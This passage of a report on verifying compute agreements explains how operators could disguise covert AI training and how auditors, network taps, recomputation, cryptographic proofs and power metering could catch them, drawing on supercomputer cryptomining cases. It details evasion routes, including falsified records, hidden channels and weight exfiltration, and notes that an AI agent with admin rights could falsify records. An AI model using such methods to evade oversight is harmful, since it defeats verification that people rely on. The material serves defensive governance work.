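Links between entries would make false labels harder to maintain. If an agent started a training job, the agent's entry should point to the job and the job's entry should point back. An operator that relabelled the job would have to change both entries and anything else linked to them.

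The company would then use AI systems and human reviewers to classify the work by whether it improves AI capabilities. Companies have an incentive to describe capability research as something else, so Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI progress. The earlier *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes it as a key challenge to decide which activities to count. Classification is simpler at a site declared for inference only, because any entry for research and development would contradict the declaration.

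Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% figure is tentative.

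Suppose the 6% refers to a cluster's total compute. In the running example, it would be 4.3 million GPU-hours a month, enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An audit that accurate would easily expose a 30% secret share, and an operator staying within the 6% margin would need more than 16 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the operator could still complete several runs a month that each exceed the limit in the MIRI draft.

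Some deceptions would remain possible, and Dean and Larsen name two that closely resemble a cover story: executives could lie, or a group inside the company could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. To discourage lying, they would put the reports in documents that carry legal liability, such as financial disclosures. A company's board might then investigate the reports itself before signing, but legal liability would do little to deter a government that is running the secret project.

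### How many records to check

An auditor cannot examine every record, but sampling them with equal probability would be a mistake, because a covert training run might be a single record among thousands from routine jobs. On the LUMI supercomputer, one of the 12 volunteers submitted 88% of the jobs, and those jobs ran only standard system programs, such as the ones that create and delete folders.

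Dean and Larsen instead propose publishing descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Their sample covers only work that the company says does not improve capabilities. A verifier checking a declared inference service should also sample customer inference, since a secret run would probably be hidden there.

If a share *v* of the recorded GPU-hours is false and the auditor draws *n* samples weighted by GPU-hours, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

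1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*.

A sample of 30 records will almost certainly include one from a violation that uses 30% of the cluster, because the chance of missing it is 0.7^30, or about 1 in 44,000. For a violation that uses 1%, the chance of finding it is only 26%. A sample of 300 raises that to 95%. In the running example, 1% of the cluster is a thousand chips, which can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. An auditor who checks 30 records a month would miss a single run of that size about three times in four.

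An auditor who draws a false record may not recognise it, because it may have a plausible description, a real owner and a sensible number of chips. If the auditor recognises a false record with probability *r*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *vr*)^*n*.

| False share of GPU-hours | Samples | Chance of drawing a false record | Chance of detection if the auditor recognises half | Chance of detection if the auditor recognises one in ten |
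|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 60% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that each false record gives the auditor an independent chance to detect the lie. If all the false records rest on the same invented customer, an auditor who accepts one will probably accept the rest. It may therefore be better to examine 30 records thoroughly than 300 superficially. A thorough check could include reading the code, inspecting the data, talking to the owner, and rerunning part of the work to see whether it gives the recorded result.

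The verifier should draw the sample of jobs itself, after the operator has handed over the complete list. Before sampling, it has to check the list's total against the chip count, since a sample can't include a job that was left off the list.

### Who would have to falsify the records

The main weakness of all these audits is that the operator writes the records. One partial remedy is to commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will ask for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps capture evidence of the work and the verifier immediately receives signed hashes of it. The operator keeps the confidential data but later has to submit a random part of it to a secure facility for checking. Any data that the operator had altered would no longer match its hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O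 Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for all information entering and leaving a data centre.

Until such systems are ready to deploy, the verifier can work out how many people each kind of falsification would involve. A false job name is the easiest kind and the most likely, because it needs only the person who submits the job, who in a covert run may already be a knowing participant.

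Leaving jobs out of the records requires help from the scheduler's administrators. By default, only a system's most privileged account can read or change Slurm's log file, so few people could delete entries from it. The administrators would also have to explain to colleagues why 30,000 working chips are missing from the cluster's reports. If the operator lists the chips as broken, the technicians who maintain them can see them running.

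A false customer involves more people. Someone has to create the account, someone has to supply the money, and an accountant has to record the payments. Storage staff would have to alter or explain the disk records, and an executive would have to sign any disclosure. Most of these people could believe the cover story while doing their normal jobs, but a request to change a record gives them a reason to doubt it. They could also report when the request was made and who made it.

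An AI agent with administrator rights could make many of the record changes needed to support a cover story, so nobody would have to ask a colleague to make them. The verifier should therefore request a list of every person and agent that can edit the job, billing and storage records, and compare it with the list of people with access to the restricted project. Anyone on both lists could have changed the records to fit the cover story.

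## How secret cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers was caught

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented case of people obtaining computing time for one purpose and using it for another. A mining program repeats a calculation an enormous number of times to find an answer that earns new coins. The main costs are machines and electricity, so mining can be profitable for the miner when a university pays for both.

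| Machine | When, and for how long | Miner's gain | Cost to the institution | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US centres funded by the National Science Foundation | Reported in March 2014 | About 78 bitcoins, then worth $8,000–10,000 | More than $152,000 | A weekend connection to a foreign site |
| Harvard's Odyssey | February 2014 | Unknown | "Significant resources" | Not disclosed |
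| Computers at Sarov, a Russian nuclear centre | May to September 2017 | Some bitcoins | $17,700 | An attempt to connect an isolated machine to the internet |
| Clemson University's Palmetto | About 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Full load when nobody was using the machine |
| Two machines at CSIRO, Australia's science agency | Just over a month in early 2018 | A$9,422 | A$76,668 | Impaired performance |
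| Supercomputers across Europe | November 2019 to May 2020 | Unknown; mining confirmed only in places | Days or weeks offline | Contact with a mining server; warnings from other centres |

As far as the published accounts record, none of these investigations began with a report from a colleague. By contrast, it was mostly insiders who exposed the older cover stories, such as Crypto AG's.

### Insiders with valid logins

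The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for supercomputers that American academics share. According to the inspector general's *Closeout Memorandum*, staff at one centre noticed on a weekend that a researcher's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and asked him about it, and he said he had started the work as part of his research. The staff established that the work was bitcoin mining and alerted the other NSF centres, one of which found more mining. His home institution then discovered that he had mined another currency, Litecoin, on its machines.

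In March 2014, the NSF Office of Inspector General reported that the researcher claimed to have been running tests, but that neither university had authorised them. He had reached one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe, possibly to conceal his activity. NSF suspended him from funding across the government. But he was an authorised user, and investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution. The case ended with a voluntary exclusion and community service.

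Harvard disclosed less about its case that year. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email about someone who had used the Odyssey cluster to enter a mining contest. The university permanently barred that person from its research computers, and officials declined to comment.

The miner at CSIRO was a contractor who joined in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports that he installed and ran 2,903 command scripts on two machines, slowing both for other users. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO detected a "serious impairment" of its systems and reported it immediately. Police searched his home in March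 2018, and in September 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community.

AVNetwork's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer* describes how a systems architect realised something was wrong when the supercomputer, Palmetto, was at peak capacity although no students, faculty or researchers were using it.

Accounts of the Sarov case conflict. In 2018, a spokesperson for the nuclear centre said that staff had attempted to mine but "were stopped in time". The Independent's *Russian scientists arrested for ‘mining bitcoin’ on supercomputer at nuclear facility* adds that the security department received an alert when engineers tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet. Court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) describe activity on unused computers, mostly at night, from May to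 September 2017. A defence lawyer quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) said the men had written software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoins before they were caught.

They may not have used the supercomputer. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites the court's press service, which mentioned only unused work computers on the local network. One man went to prison, another received a suspended sentence and the third paid a fine. If the court's dates are right, the activity lasted up to five months at a guarded nuclear weapons laboratory, compared with 97 days for the secret training run in the running example.

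### Intruders in Europe and since

In May 2020, research centres across Europe took supercomputers offline after discovering that intruders had used stolen logins to move between them. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists five clusters that a single German service had to close. The evidence that the motive was mining is mixed, though many reports said it was. EGI (2020), a federation of European computing centres, said that mining software had affected the machines "in some instances".

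EGI's security team had described two incidents that, SecurityWeek reported, "may or may not be correlated." According to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), the compromised machines in one incident contacted a server that coordinates mining. In the other, the intruders installed one program that gave them full control of a machine and another that removed their traces from its logs. Cado Security considered them linked, partly because both involved logins from the same compromised computer in Poland.

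Operators of the affected machines were more doubtful that mining was the motive. The University of Edinburgh, which ran the British national supercomputer ARCHER, called the mining reports incorrect in a statement carried in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). In *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) recalls leading the response at the University of Bath and suspecting that mining "might well be camouflage" for something else. Six months after the shutdowns, Buchmüller still described the motive as unknown in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020).

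Buchmüller, who headed scientific computing at a centre in Karlsruhe, says the break-ins happened between November 2019 and March 2020. Some intruders therefore had access for up to six months before the centres shut their machines down. Bath learned of the problem only because other centres had found it. According to Davenport, staff at the Jülich centre in Germany told the German office of Cray, a supercomputer maker. That office told Cray's British office, which warned ARCHER.

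The most serious recent case is still an allegation. Kovacs (2026), in *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers*, reports that a US grand jury indicted two Canadians for secretly mining the currency Electroneum on university supercomputers for years. Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*, identifies the two men, one of whom Canada has extradited. If the allegation is true, the mining lasted far longer than in any case in the table.

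South Africa's Lengau supercomputer also suffered a breach in late May 2026. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister blamed vulnerabilities in an ageing system. The article's keywords include mining malware, but this is weak evidence that anyone mined on Lengau.

### Detection methods

Miners usually work in pools, in which many machines share the search and the reward. Each machine must communicate with a coordinating server, so administrators can look for connections to known pools. CERT-EU, the cyber-security team for the EU's institutions, observed in 2019 that miners limit their use of each processor to avoid notice, but working together still leaves traces. In the European intrusions, the mining server was probably private, so a list of public pools would not have included it. Cado Security still found the server's security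 certificate on eight other servers, including one in a supercomputer cluster at an American university.

Power consumption is another possible clue. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the director of the Leibniz centre near Munich said that his staff would notice immediately if power consumption suddenly rose. Monitoring power should help catch someone who starts up idle machines, but on a busy machine mining replaces other work, so total consumption may barely change. Running at night can also make a rise harder to notice, and CryptoSlate reports that one mining program in the European intrusions ran only then.

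Researchers next tried to identify programs by their behaviour. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) uses patterns in power consumption to identify what a supercomputer is running, without slowing it down. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) uses hardware performance counters, small processor registers that count events such as memory accesses. Mining repeats the same few operations, so the counts form a recognisable pattern. This pattern depends on the currency, because bitcoin mining mainly strains the processor while Monero mining mainly strains memory, so the researchers tested every currency that the ten largest pools mined. Jakobsche and colleagues tested a third approach on LUMI, using fingerprints based on a program's files instead of its behaviour.

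The published accounts do not describe a trained classifier catching any of these miners. False alarms are one reason such tools are hard to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of mining jobs and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. If one of the 13,448 jobs in the LUMI study had been mining, the detector would have raised about 134 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would have been real. Administrators would soon stop reading the alarms. A verifier looking for frontier training has an easier task in this respect because it can ignore jobs too small to matter.

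The verifier's task is harder in another respect. There is no lawful reason to mine on a research supercomputer, so identifying a mining program is almost enough to prove misuse. On an AI cluster, the operator has already declared that AI workloads are running, so correctly identifying one gives the verifier no new information.

### When the institution is the deceiver

In all these cases, the miner was acting against the institution that owned the machine, and the institution's administrators wanted to stop the misuse. The NSF researcher's excuse failed because the centre's staff were free to compare it with what his account was running. In covert training, the operator would give the excuse and would also employ the people who notice the anomaly.

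Suppose an administrator in the running example sees 30,000 chips at full load on a quiet weekend, much the same anomaly that the architect at Clemson noticed. A manager explains that a confidential customer has booked the chips and doesn't want anyone to inspect the job. The administrator may have no authority to check, and there may be nobody more senior who wants to know. A colleague closes the alert, and the run continues.

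A covert training run should be far easier to notice than the mining was. The $140 million run in this report's example would cost roughly 900 times as much as the NSF researcher's mining. A covert run is therefore more likely to escape discovery because someone explains the alarms away than because it triggers none. For each alarm that exposed a miner, the verifier needs to know how an operator might explain it and whether outsiders can check that explanation.

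| Alarm | Explanation an operator could give | What the verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to an outside server | None needed, since training can stay inside the site | Very little, so a lack of such connections is not reassuring |
| Full load with few users | A confidential customer, or a long stress test | The customer's own records and payments |
| Slower service for everyone else | Growing demand | When chips left the service, and who ordered it |
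| A jump in power consumption | New chips starting work | Delivery and installation dates |

The verifier should also ask for the history of the alarms, including which alerts staff closed without investigating, who told them to close those alerts, and which machines the security team does not monitor. A cloud company may have good reason not to monitor customers' machines, which hold private data, but it would find it much harder to justify exempting 30,000 chips that no customer has rented. The operator can rewrite this history more easily than a miner could, because its administrators already have access to the machines. The European intruders had to break into a machine before they could clean its logs.

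In two of the cases, warnings from outside the institution helped catch the mining. One NSF centre alerted the others, and Cray's offices passed Jülich's warning to Britain. A company that supplies or repairs equipment at many sites could similarly notice that one declared inference service behaves unlike the rest. Its contract with the operator would probably forbid it from telling the verifier, so it would need permission.

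Mining also gives the person hiding it more freedom than training does. It splits into independent pieces, so a miner can use one idle server or a thousand, and stop before staff arrive in the morning. A pretraining run needs some chips that stay available, even with Decoupled DiLoCo, which can also use capacity that is free only at night. A miner can slow down to avoid attention at little risk, because the coins already earned are safe, but a training operator that ran its chips at half speed would double the length of the run.

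Reinforcement learning is closer to mining because rollouts can use whatever capacity is free, but it doesn't need to connect to an outside pool. Network alarms will therefore probably be of little use against covert rollouts, and verifiers should rely more on comparing the load with the number of users.

If an inspector found unexplained load, the operator could also blame it on a rogue employee mining cryptocurrency, much as Crypto AG's managers admitted to a smaller secret to protect a larger one. Real mining leaves evidence that is hard to fake afterwards, so the operator should be able to produce the account, the program, the traffic to a pool and preferably the coins. In the NSF case, the US government auctioned the bitcoins and returned almost $820,000 to the foundation, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). Mining also does not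 need a fast network between servers or files of many terabytes, so the excuse is false if the suspicious machines were exchanging gradients and saving their state every few hours.

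## Comparing a claimed inference service with its traffic

To compare a cluster's load with its users, a verifier has to know how much computing those users need. For an inference service, one formula gives an estimate:

expected GPU-hours = tokens × FLOP per token ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600).

Suppose the operator in the running example reports its users honestly but claims that serving them takes all 100,000 chips. The verifier can test the claim in five steps.

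1. Multiply the users by the tokens each one needs. If 100 million people a day use 30,000 tokens each, counting text the model reads as well as text it writes, the service handles 3 trillion tokens a day.
2. Find the FLOP per token, which is about twice the number of weights the model uses for each token (its active parameters). With 100 billion active parameters, that is 2 × 10^11.
3. Estimate what a chip achieves. At 10% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^17 operations an hour.
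4. Divide the total work by that figure. The users need about 1.7 million GPU-hours a day.
5. Subtract the result from the 2.4 million GPU-hours that the cluster supplies. About 0.7 million are left over, or 30% of the cluster, and the operator has to explain them.

If the whole cluster ran inference at that efficiency, it would serve about 49 million tokens a second, or 4.3 trillion a day. At four bytes per token, the text would take up only about 1.6 gigabits a second, roughly the traffic of 300 people streaming high-definition video. Secret training would reduce that figure by half a gigabit a second, and a few customers sending images could easily make up the difference. The verifier therefore has to count tokens, because the volume of data leaving the site gives almost no indication of how heavily the chips are used.

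### How 30% of a cluster can disappear in the estimate

The remainder is only as reliable as the figures in the formula, and a modest error in any one of them could account for all 30,000 secret chips.

| Quantity | Verifier's figure | Figure that would explain the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 10% | 7% |
| Requests that a chip processes together | 30 | 21 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 143 billion |
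| Earlier text in each conversation | Very little | About 26,000 tokens |
| Tokens a day | 3 trillion | 4.3 trillion |

Utilisation depends mostly on batching, or processing several requests together. To generate one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a chip that serves one request at a time runs at about a third of 1% of its peak speed. Utilisation rises to about 7% when 21 requests share each fetch, and to about 10% with 30. An operator might reasonably choose the smaller batch to give each customer a faster reply.

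A chip achieves higher utilisation when reading a prompt than when writing a response, because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. If utilisation were 40% for reading and 5% for writing, a service that reads three tokens for each one it writes would average about 14.5%, while one that reads and writes equal numbers of tokens would average about 9%.

Long conversations require extra computation to compare each new token with the earlier text, which the rule of two FLOP per weight leaves out. The figure of 26,000 tokens in the table is for a conventional design with 80 layers, each about 10,000 numbers wide. Many newer designs reduce this extra computation, so the verifier needs to know the model's architecture as well as its size.

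The crude test therefore catches only large mismatches. If the service handled 0.3 trillion tokens a day instead of 3 trillion, it would occupy the whole cluster only if utilisation were 0.7%, which the operator would struggle to justify. The test can't reliably detect a 30% diversion, because honest estimates can differ by that much.

A verifier can narrow the range by running the operator's own software on a few of its servers, with a sample of real requests, and measuring the GPU-hours used. If the resulting estimate were accurate to within 5% of the cluster, the operator could hide 5,000 chips instead of 30,000, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 19 months instead of 97 days. A run of that size is worth preventing, because Anthropic has disclosed that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,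 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. According to a reply, the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

### Evidence from outside the operator's records

People use chatbots less at night and at weekends, so an ordinary service's traffic rises and falls. A pretraining run does not follow that cycle. If requests halve overnight but a power meter shows that the chips stay busy, some of them are running something other than customer requests. This check is weaker for a service with customers on every continent, or with many agents that work around the clock. It also fails if the operator claims to run batch jobs during the quiet hours but uses the chips for training instead.

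Revenue is harder to interpret here than for a cloud that rents out chips by the hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written (Willison 2026). If customers paid that for 3 trillion tokens a day, three quarters of them read, the service would earn about $1.35 million a day, while its chips would cost $4.8 million at the illustrative $2 an hour. An operator losing this much may be using the chips for something it values more, but the low price may simply be for a smaller model. Free users and government subsidies also weaken the relationship between tokens and income.

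The verifier can also time requests at the busiest hour of the day, when queues should form if demand exceeds the 70% of capacity that the service really has. An operator can shorten these queues by turning away free users or switching them to a smaller model.

Companies that estimate app downloads and website visits, and services that route requests to several AI providers, have figures that the operator does not control. These figures are most useful for checking a public chatbot. They leave out businesses that connect directly under private contracts, and an operator inventing customers would probably invent that kind.

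To check the operator's logs, the verifier can send test queries with unusual wording from ordinary accounts and later look for them in the logs. A missing query shows that the logs are incomplete, but finding every query does not show that the other entries are real. An operator could add 1.3 trillion invented tokens a day to its logs and balance the calculation without using any chips to generate them. The replies are also poor evidence of which model wrote them, since judging a model by its output alone is unreliable, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out.

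### Inference with no outside users

Some real inference serves nobody outside the company. Its own agents write code and run experiments, its models generate synthetic data (text written to train other models), and reinforcement learning needs rollouts (outputs a model generates to be scored during training). All three consume tokens, just as customer requests do. An operator that labels the computing not explained by customer traffic "internal inference" may be describing the computation accurately while hiding its purpose.

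At 10% utilisation, the 30,000 secret chips could generate about 1.3 trillion tokens of rollouts a day. In two weeks, that would match the 17 trillion tokens used to pretrain the trillion-weight model described at the start. An agreement that limits training therefore has to specify whether producing rollouts counts towards the limit. If it does, the secret chips would use up the MIRI draft's whole allowance for further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP, in about nine hours.

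Unlike customer traffic, reinforcement learning rollouts usually involve many attempts at the same task, and the requests don't follow office hours. Testing a model before release produces much the same traffic, so frequent changes to the weights are a better sign of training. Reinforcement learning needs updated weights throughout, whereas an ordinary service may run one version for weeks.

Even that sign disappears if the operator uses an approved model, never changes it, and trains a different model on its output. The second model could be in the same building, so the text would never leave, or at a hidden site that buys the text as an ordinary customer. In that case, a permitted model would generate every token, the payments would be genuine, and only the buyer's use of the text would break the agreement.

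Lifland warns that a company could use its publicly deployed models, or another company's, to do AI research and then bring the results back inside. A log that separates customer requests from internal ones would record this work as customer requests.

A verifier can still limit how much these explanations cover. It should first do the calculation with outside customers only, and treat internal inference as unexplained until the operator shows what the work produced. For internal coding agents, the operator should show the code and identify the employees who asked for it. For synthetic data, it should name the model that will train on the data, but a service declared for inference only should have no such model. The verifier should examine the largest customers just as closely, particularly any that buy enormous amounts of text and have no visible product.

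### Taps at the edge of the site

The operator's own logs cannot establish whether the reported traffic was real, so several researchers propose recording it independently with network taps. A tap at the boundary captures traffic between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that boundary taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price upfront, because so little data crosses the boundary.

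The design by Cankaya and colleagues places the taps just inside the point where the site removes internet encryption. There, they handle readable requests but give the verifier only fingerprints of them. An operator could hide information in the timing of network messages or in fields that a sender can fill almost freely. The device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and sends the messages on at times the operator does not control.

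If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send secrets. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device uses a combination of the two. Optical splitters let the operator watch everything sent to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

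Storage is a larger burden than the price of the taps suggests. Services often send each token to the user separately, with about 200 bytes of overhead. If the example service sent all its tokens that way, its traffic would grow from 1.6 to about 81 gigabits a second, and the operator would have to store about 870 terabytes of records a day. Both figures are upper limits because the model reads many of the tokens instead of sending them.

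Boundary taps are meant to stop the results of covert training from leaving unnoticed, but they do not prevent the training itself. They work only if guards or cameras also stop people from carrying drives out. Fingerprints alone are not enough, because the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model could leave in under three hours at the rate of the service's ordinary text. Somebody also has to check that the text is what it appears to be.

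Taps inside the data centre could observe training directly, because gradients have to travel between racks. Cankaya puts their upfront cost at about 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's and expects them to record random samples, since there is too much traffic to record in full. The taps would miss traffic that stays inside a rack, which matters because much of a training run can fit inside one modern rack. Links within a rack are usually copper, and a passive splitter cannot copy a copper signal. Cankaya expects that devices that can do so will take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

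### Recomputing a sample of replies

Recomputation checks whether a recorded reply is genuine. The verifier picks a fingerprint at random, the operator supplies the request and the declared model, and a secure machine runs the request again. If the result matches, the declared model could have produced the reply.

An operator can add a trillion invented tokens to a log without running a model, but if a sample of them must match the declared model, it has to generate them with that model. The chips doing this work are then unavailable for training. Reusing old replies would save the work, but the verifier can look for duplicates.

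The sample can be small. Recomputing one reply in 10,000 would occupy about ten chips if the secure machine were as efficient as the original service. If an operator sent 30,000 false replies, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one. At a thousand tokens each, the 30,000 replies could carry about 120 megabytes in total. Smuggling out the trillion-weight model this way would take 500 million replies.

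The main difficulty is that honest replies do not always match. The LessWrong post *defending against model weight exfiltration* explains that the same model can answer the same prompt differently even with its random settings fixed, and that an operator could hide information in that variation. One cause is rounding, which can vary because chips may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes. If one honest reply in a thousand failed to match, checking the example service would produce about 400 false alarms a day.

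*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation. But the check would deter nobody if the operator could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. The paper proposes measuring the usual false alarms before deployment and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by identifying either an error or a deliberate violation.

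More tolerant comparisons would also help. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints the intermediate numbers a model computes, using a method that gives similar numbers similar fingerprints. The comparison should therefore allow small rounding differences but still detect a substituted model.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that recomputation could reduce the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%. At 0.01% of the example service's text, the two-terabyte file would take more than three years to send out. The same limit would stop an operator from smuggling out large numbers of rollouts as disguised replies. It would not stop the operator from openly selling rollouts to an accomplice, because those replies are genuine and would match when recomputed.

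### Cryptographic proof of inference

Recomputation requires a secure machine that can see the model and the customers' requests, and rival states may not agree on who should build it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by giving mathematical evidence that a computation was correct, which others can check without learning the secret data.

Until recently, such proofs required far too much computation for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and proposed checks that need less computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues also looked for lighter proofs for the same reason in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

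In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it developed with researchers from several universities and companies. A provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. It can then send each reply with a proof that those weights produced it. One possible use Anthropic lists is verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. On one H100, FlashProve produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, which took 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for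 FlashProve.

At that overhead, proving every reply in the running example would take 7 to 9.5 million chips. Proving one in 10,000 would take 700 to 950 chips, or just under 1% of the cluster. The verifier would need about 80 ordinary processors running constantly to check the proofs. The operator must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, so this method would work best if boundary taps had already fingerprinted every reply.

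A proof can also settle the number of active parameters, one of the least certain figures in the traffic calculation. If the proof fixes the model's design, an operator that has committed to a model cannot serve one with 100 billion active parameters and claim the computing for 143 billion. But a training rollout from the committed model would pass as easily as a customer's reply, and the proof doesn't cover chips that produced no declared output.

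| Check | Approximate cost | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps | Under 0.01% of the data centre's price | Which messages entered and left | Training whose results stay inside |
| Taps between racks | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price | Whether racks exchange unexplained data | Work inside one rack |
| Recomputing one reply in 10,000 | About 10 chips, plus a secure facility | That the declared model could have written the replies | Rollouts, and work with no declared output |
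| Proving one reply in 10,000 | 700–950 chips | That the committed model wrote the replies | The same |

These methods give the verifier evidence of how many tokens were processed and which model was used, but the verifier still has to count GPU-hours and measure how long the chips needed for that work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes also recording which hardware processed each piece of work and when, so that the verifier could trace unexplained hours to particular machines.

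### Whether to verify inference first

Inference-only verification means confirming that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that interest in developing this first is growing, and that *AI 2040* explicitly recommends it, with verified training to follow. Lui describes the alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits, as arguably more technically demanding.

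The main reason to start with inference is that the simpler check could be ready sooner. David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if verification tools were closer to ready, because data centres could then restart under a ban on training.

Besides recomputation, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained model would be erased before the operator could finish copying it to the inference servers. The paper argues that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research. The measures might also take about a year to put in place, which leaves little margin if AI is already accelerating research, as it is at the leading companies.

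Lui objects to concentrating all or most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but does not consider it useless or propose tackling training verification directly instead. One reason for caution is that the method suits a complete pause on training. If governments agreed only to slow training, as in the later stages of *AI 2040*, inspectors with inference-only tools could not tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one.

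Lifland warns that even under a complete pause on training runs, unused improvements accumulate if research on better algorithms continues, and progress could jump when training resumes. Agents can do much of that research as ordinary inference on a permitted model, so a data centre could pass every check of its replies while helping to prepare the next training run.

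## Measuring power to tell training from declared work

Checks on an inference service's replies do not cover chips that send no replies. Those chips still draw power, and the amount varies with the work they do. A verifier that measures power draw can look for training without reading the operator's code or its customers' messages.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

In pretraining, the chips draw a lot of power while calculating gradients and less while combining them, and the cycle repeats at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle that other researchers based on published measurements. In the model, a cycle lasts about a second, calculation takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by roughly 30% for the rest.

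The drops add up because the chips pause together. At the Apertus run's 0.83 kilowatts per chip, the 30,000 secret chips in the running example would draw about 25 megawatts, so the site's power would swing by roughly 7 megawatts every second.

During inference, the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work keeps changing. Separate copies of a model also run independently, so their power fluctuations partly cancel. The total power of a thousand independent copies fluctuates only about 30 times as much as that of one copy, whereas the total for a thousand synchronised machines fluctuates a thousand times as much as that of one machine.

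A cycle typically lasts one second, but the Apertus run took about six seconds per step. Kimpson and colleagues searched only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so they might have missed the run's main cycle, though shorter ones within each step could have remained visible. A verifier can search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of the recording.

### Why the verifier needs its own meter

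Nvidia's chips report their own power, temperature and memory use, so these readings are the easiest to collect. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, show that the readings are enough to recognise training. But the operator's software reads the sensors, so it could invent the values or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant sensor readings, signed transmission and protected monitoring software.

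A meter outside the chip avoids that problem but requires access to the site. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of a single chip. The cluster in the running example would need 100,000 such coils and probably inspectors on site to protect them. A meter on the building's supply is much easier to install, but it records only the total power used inside.

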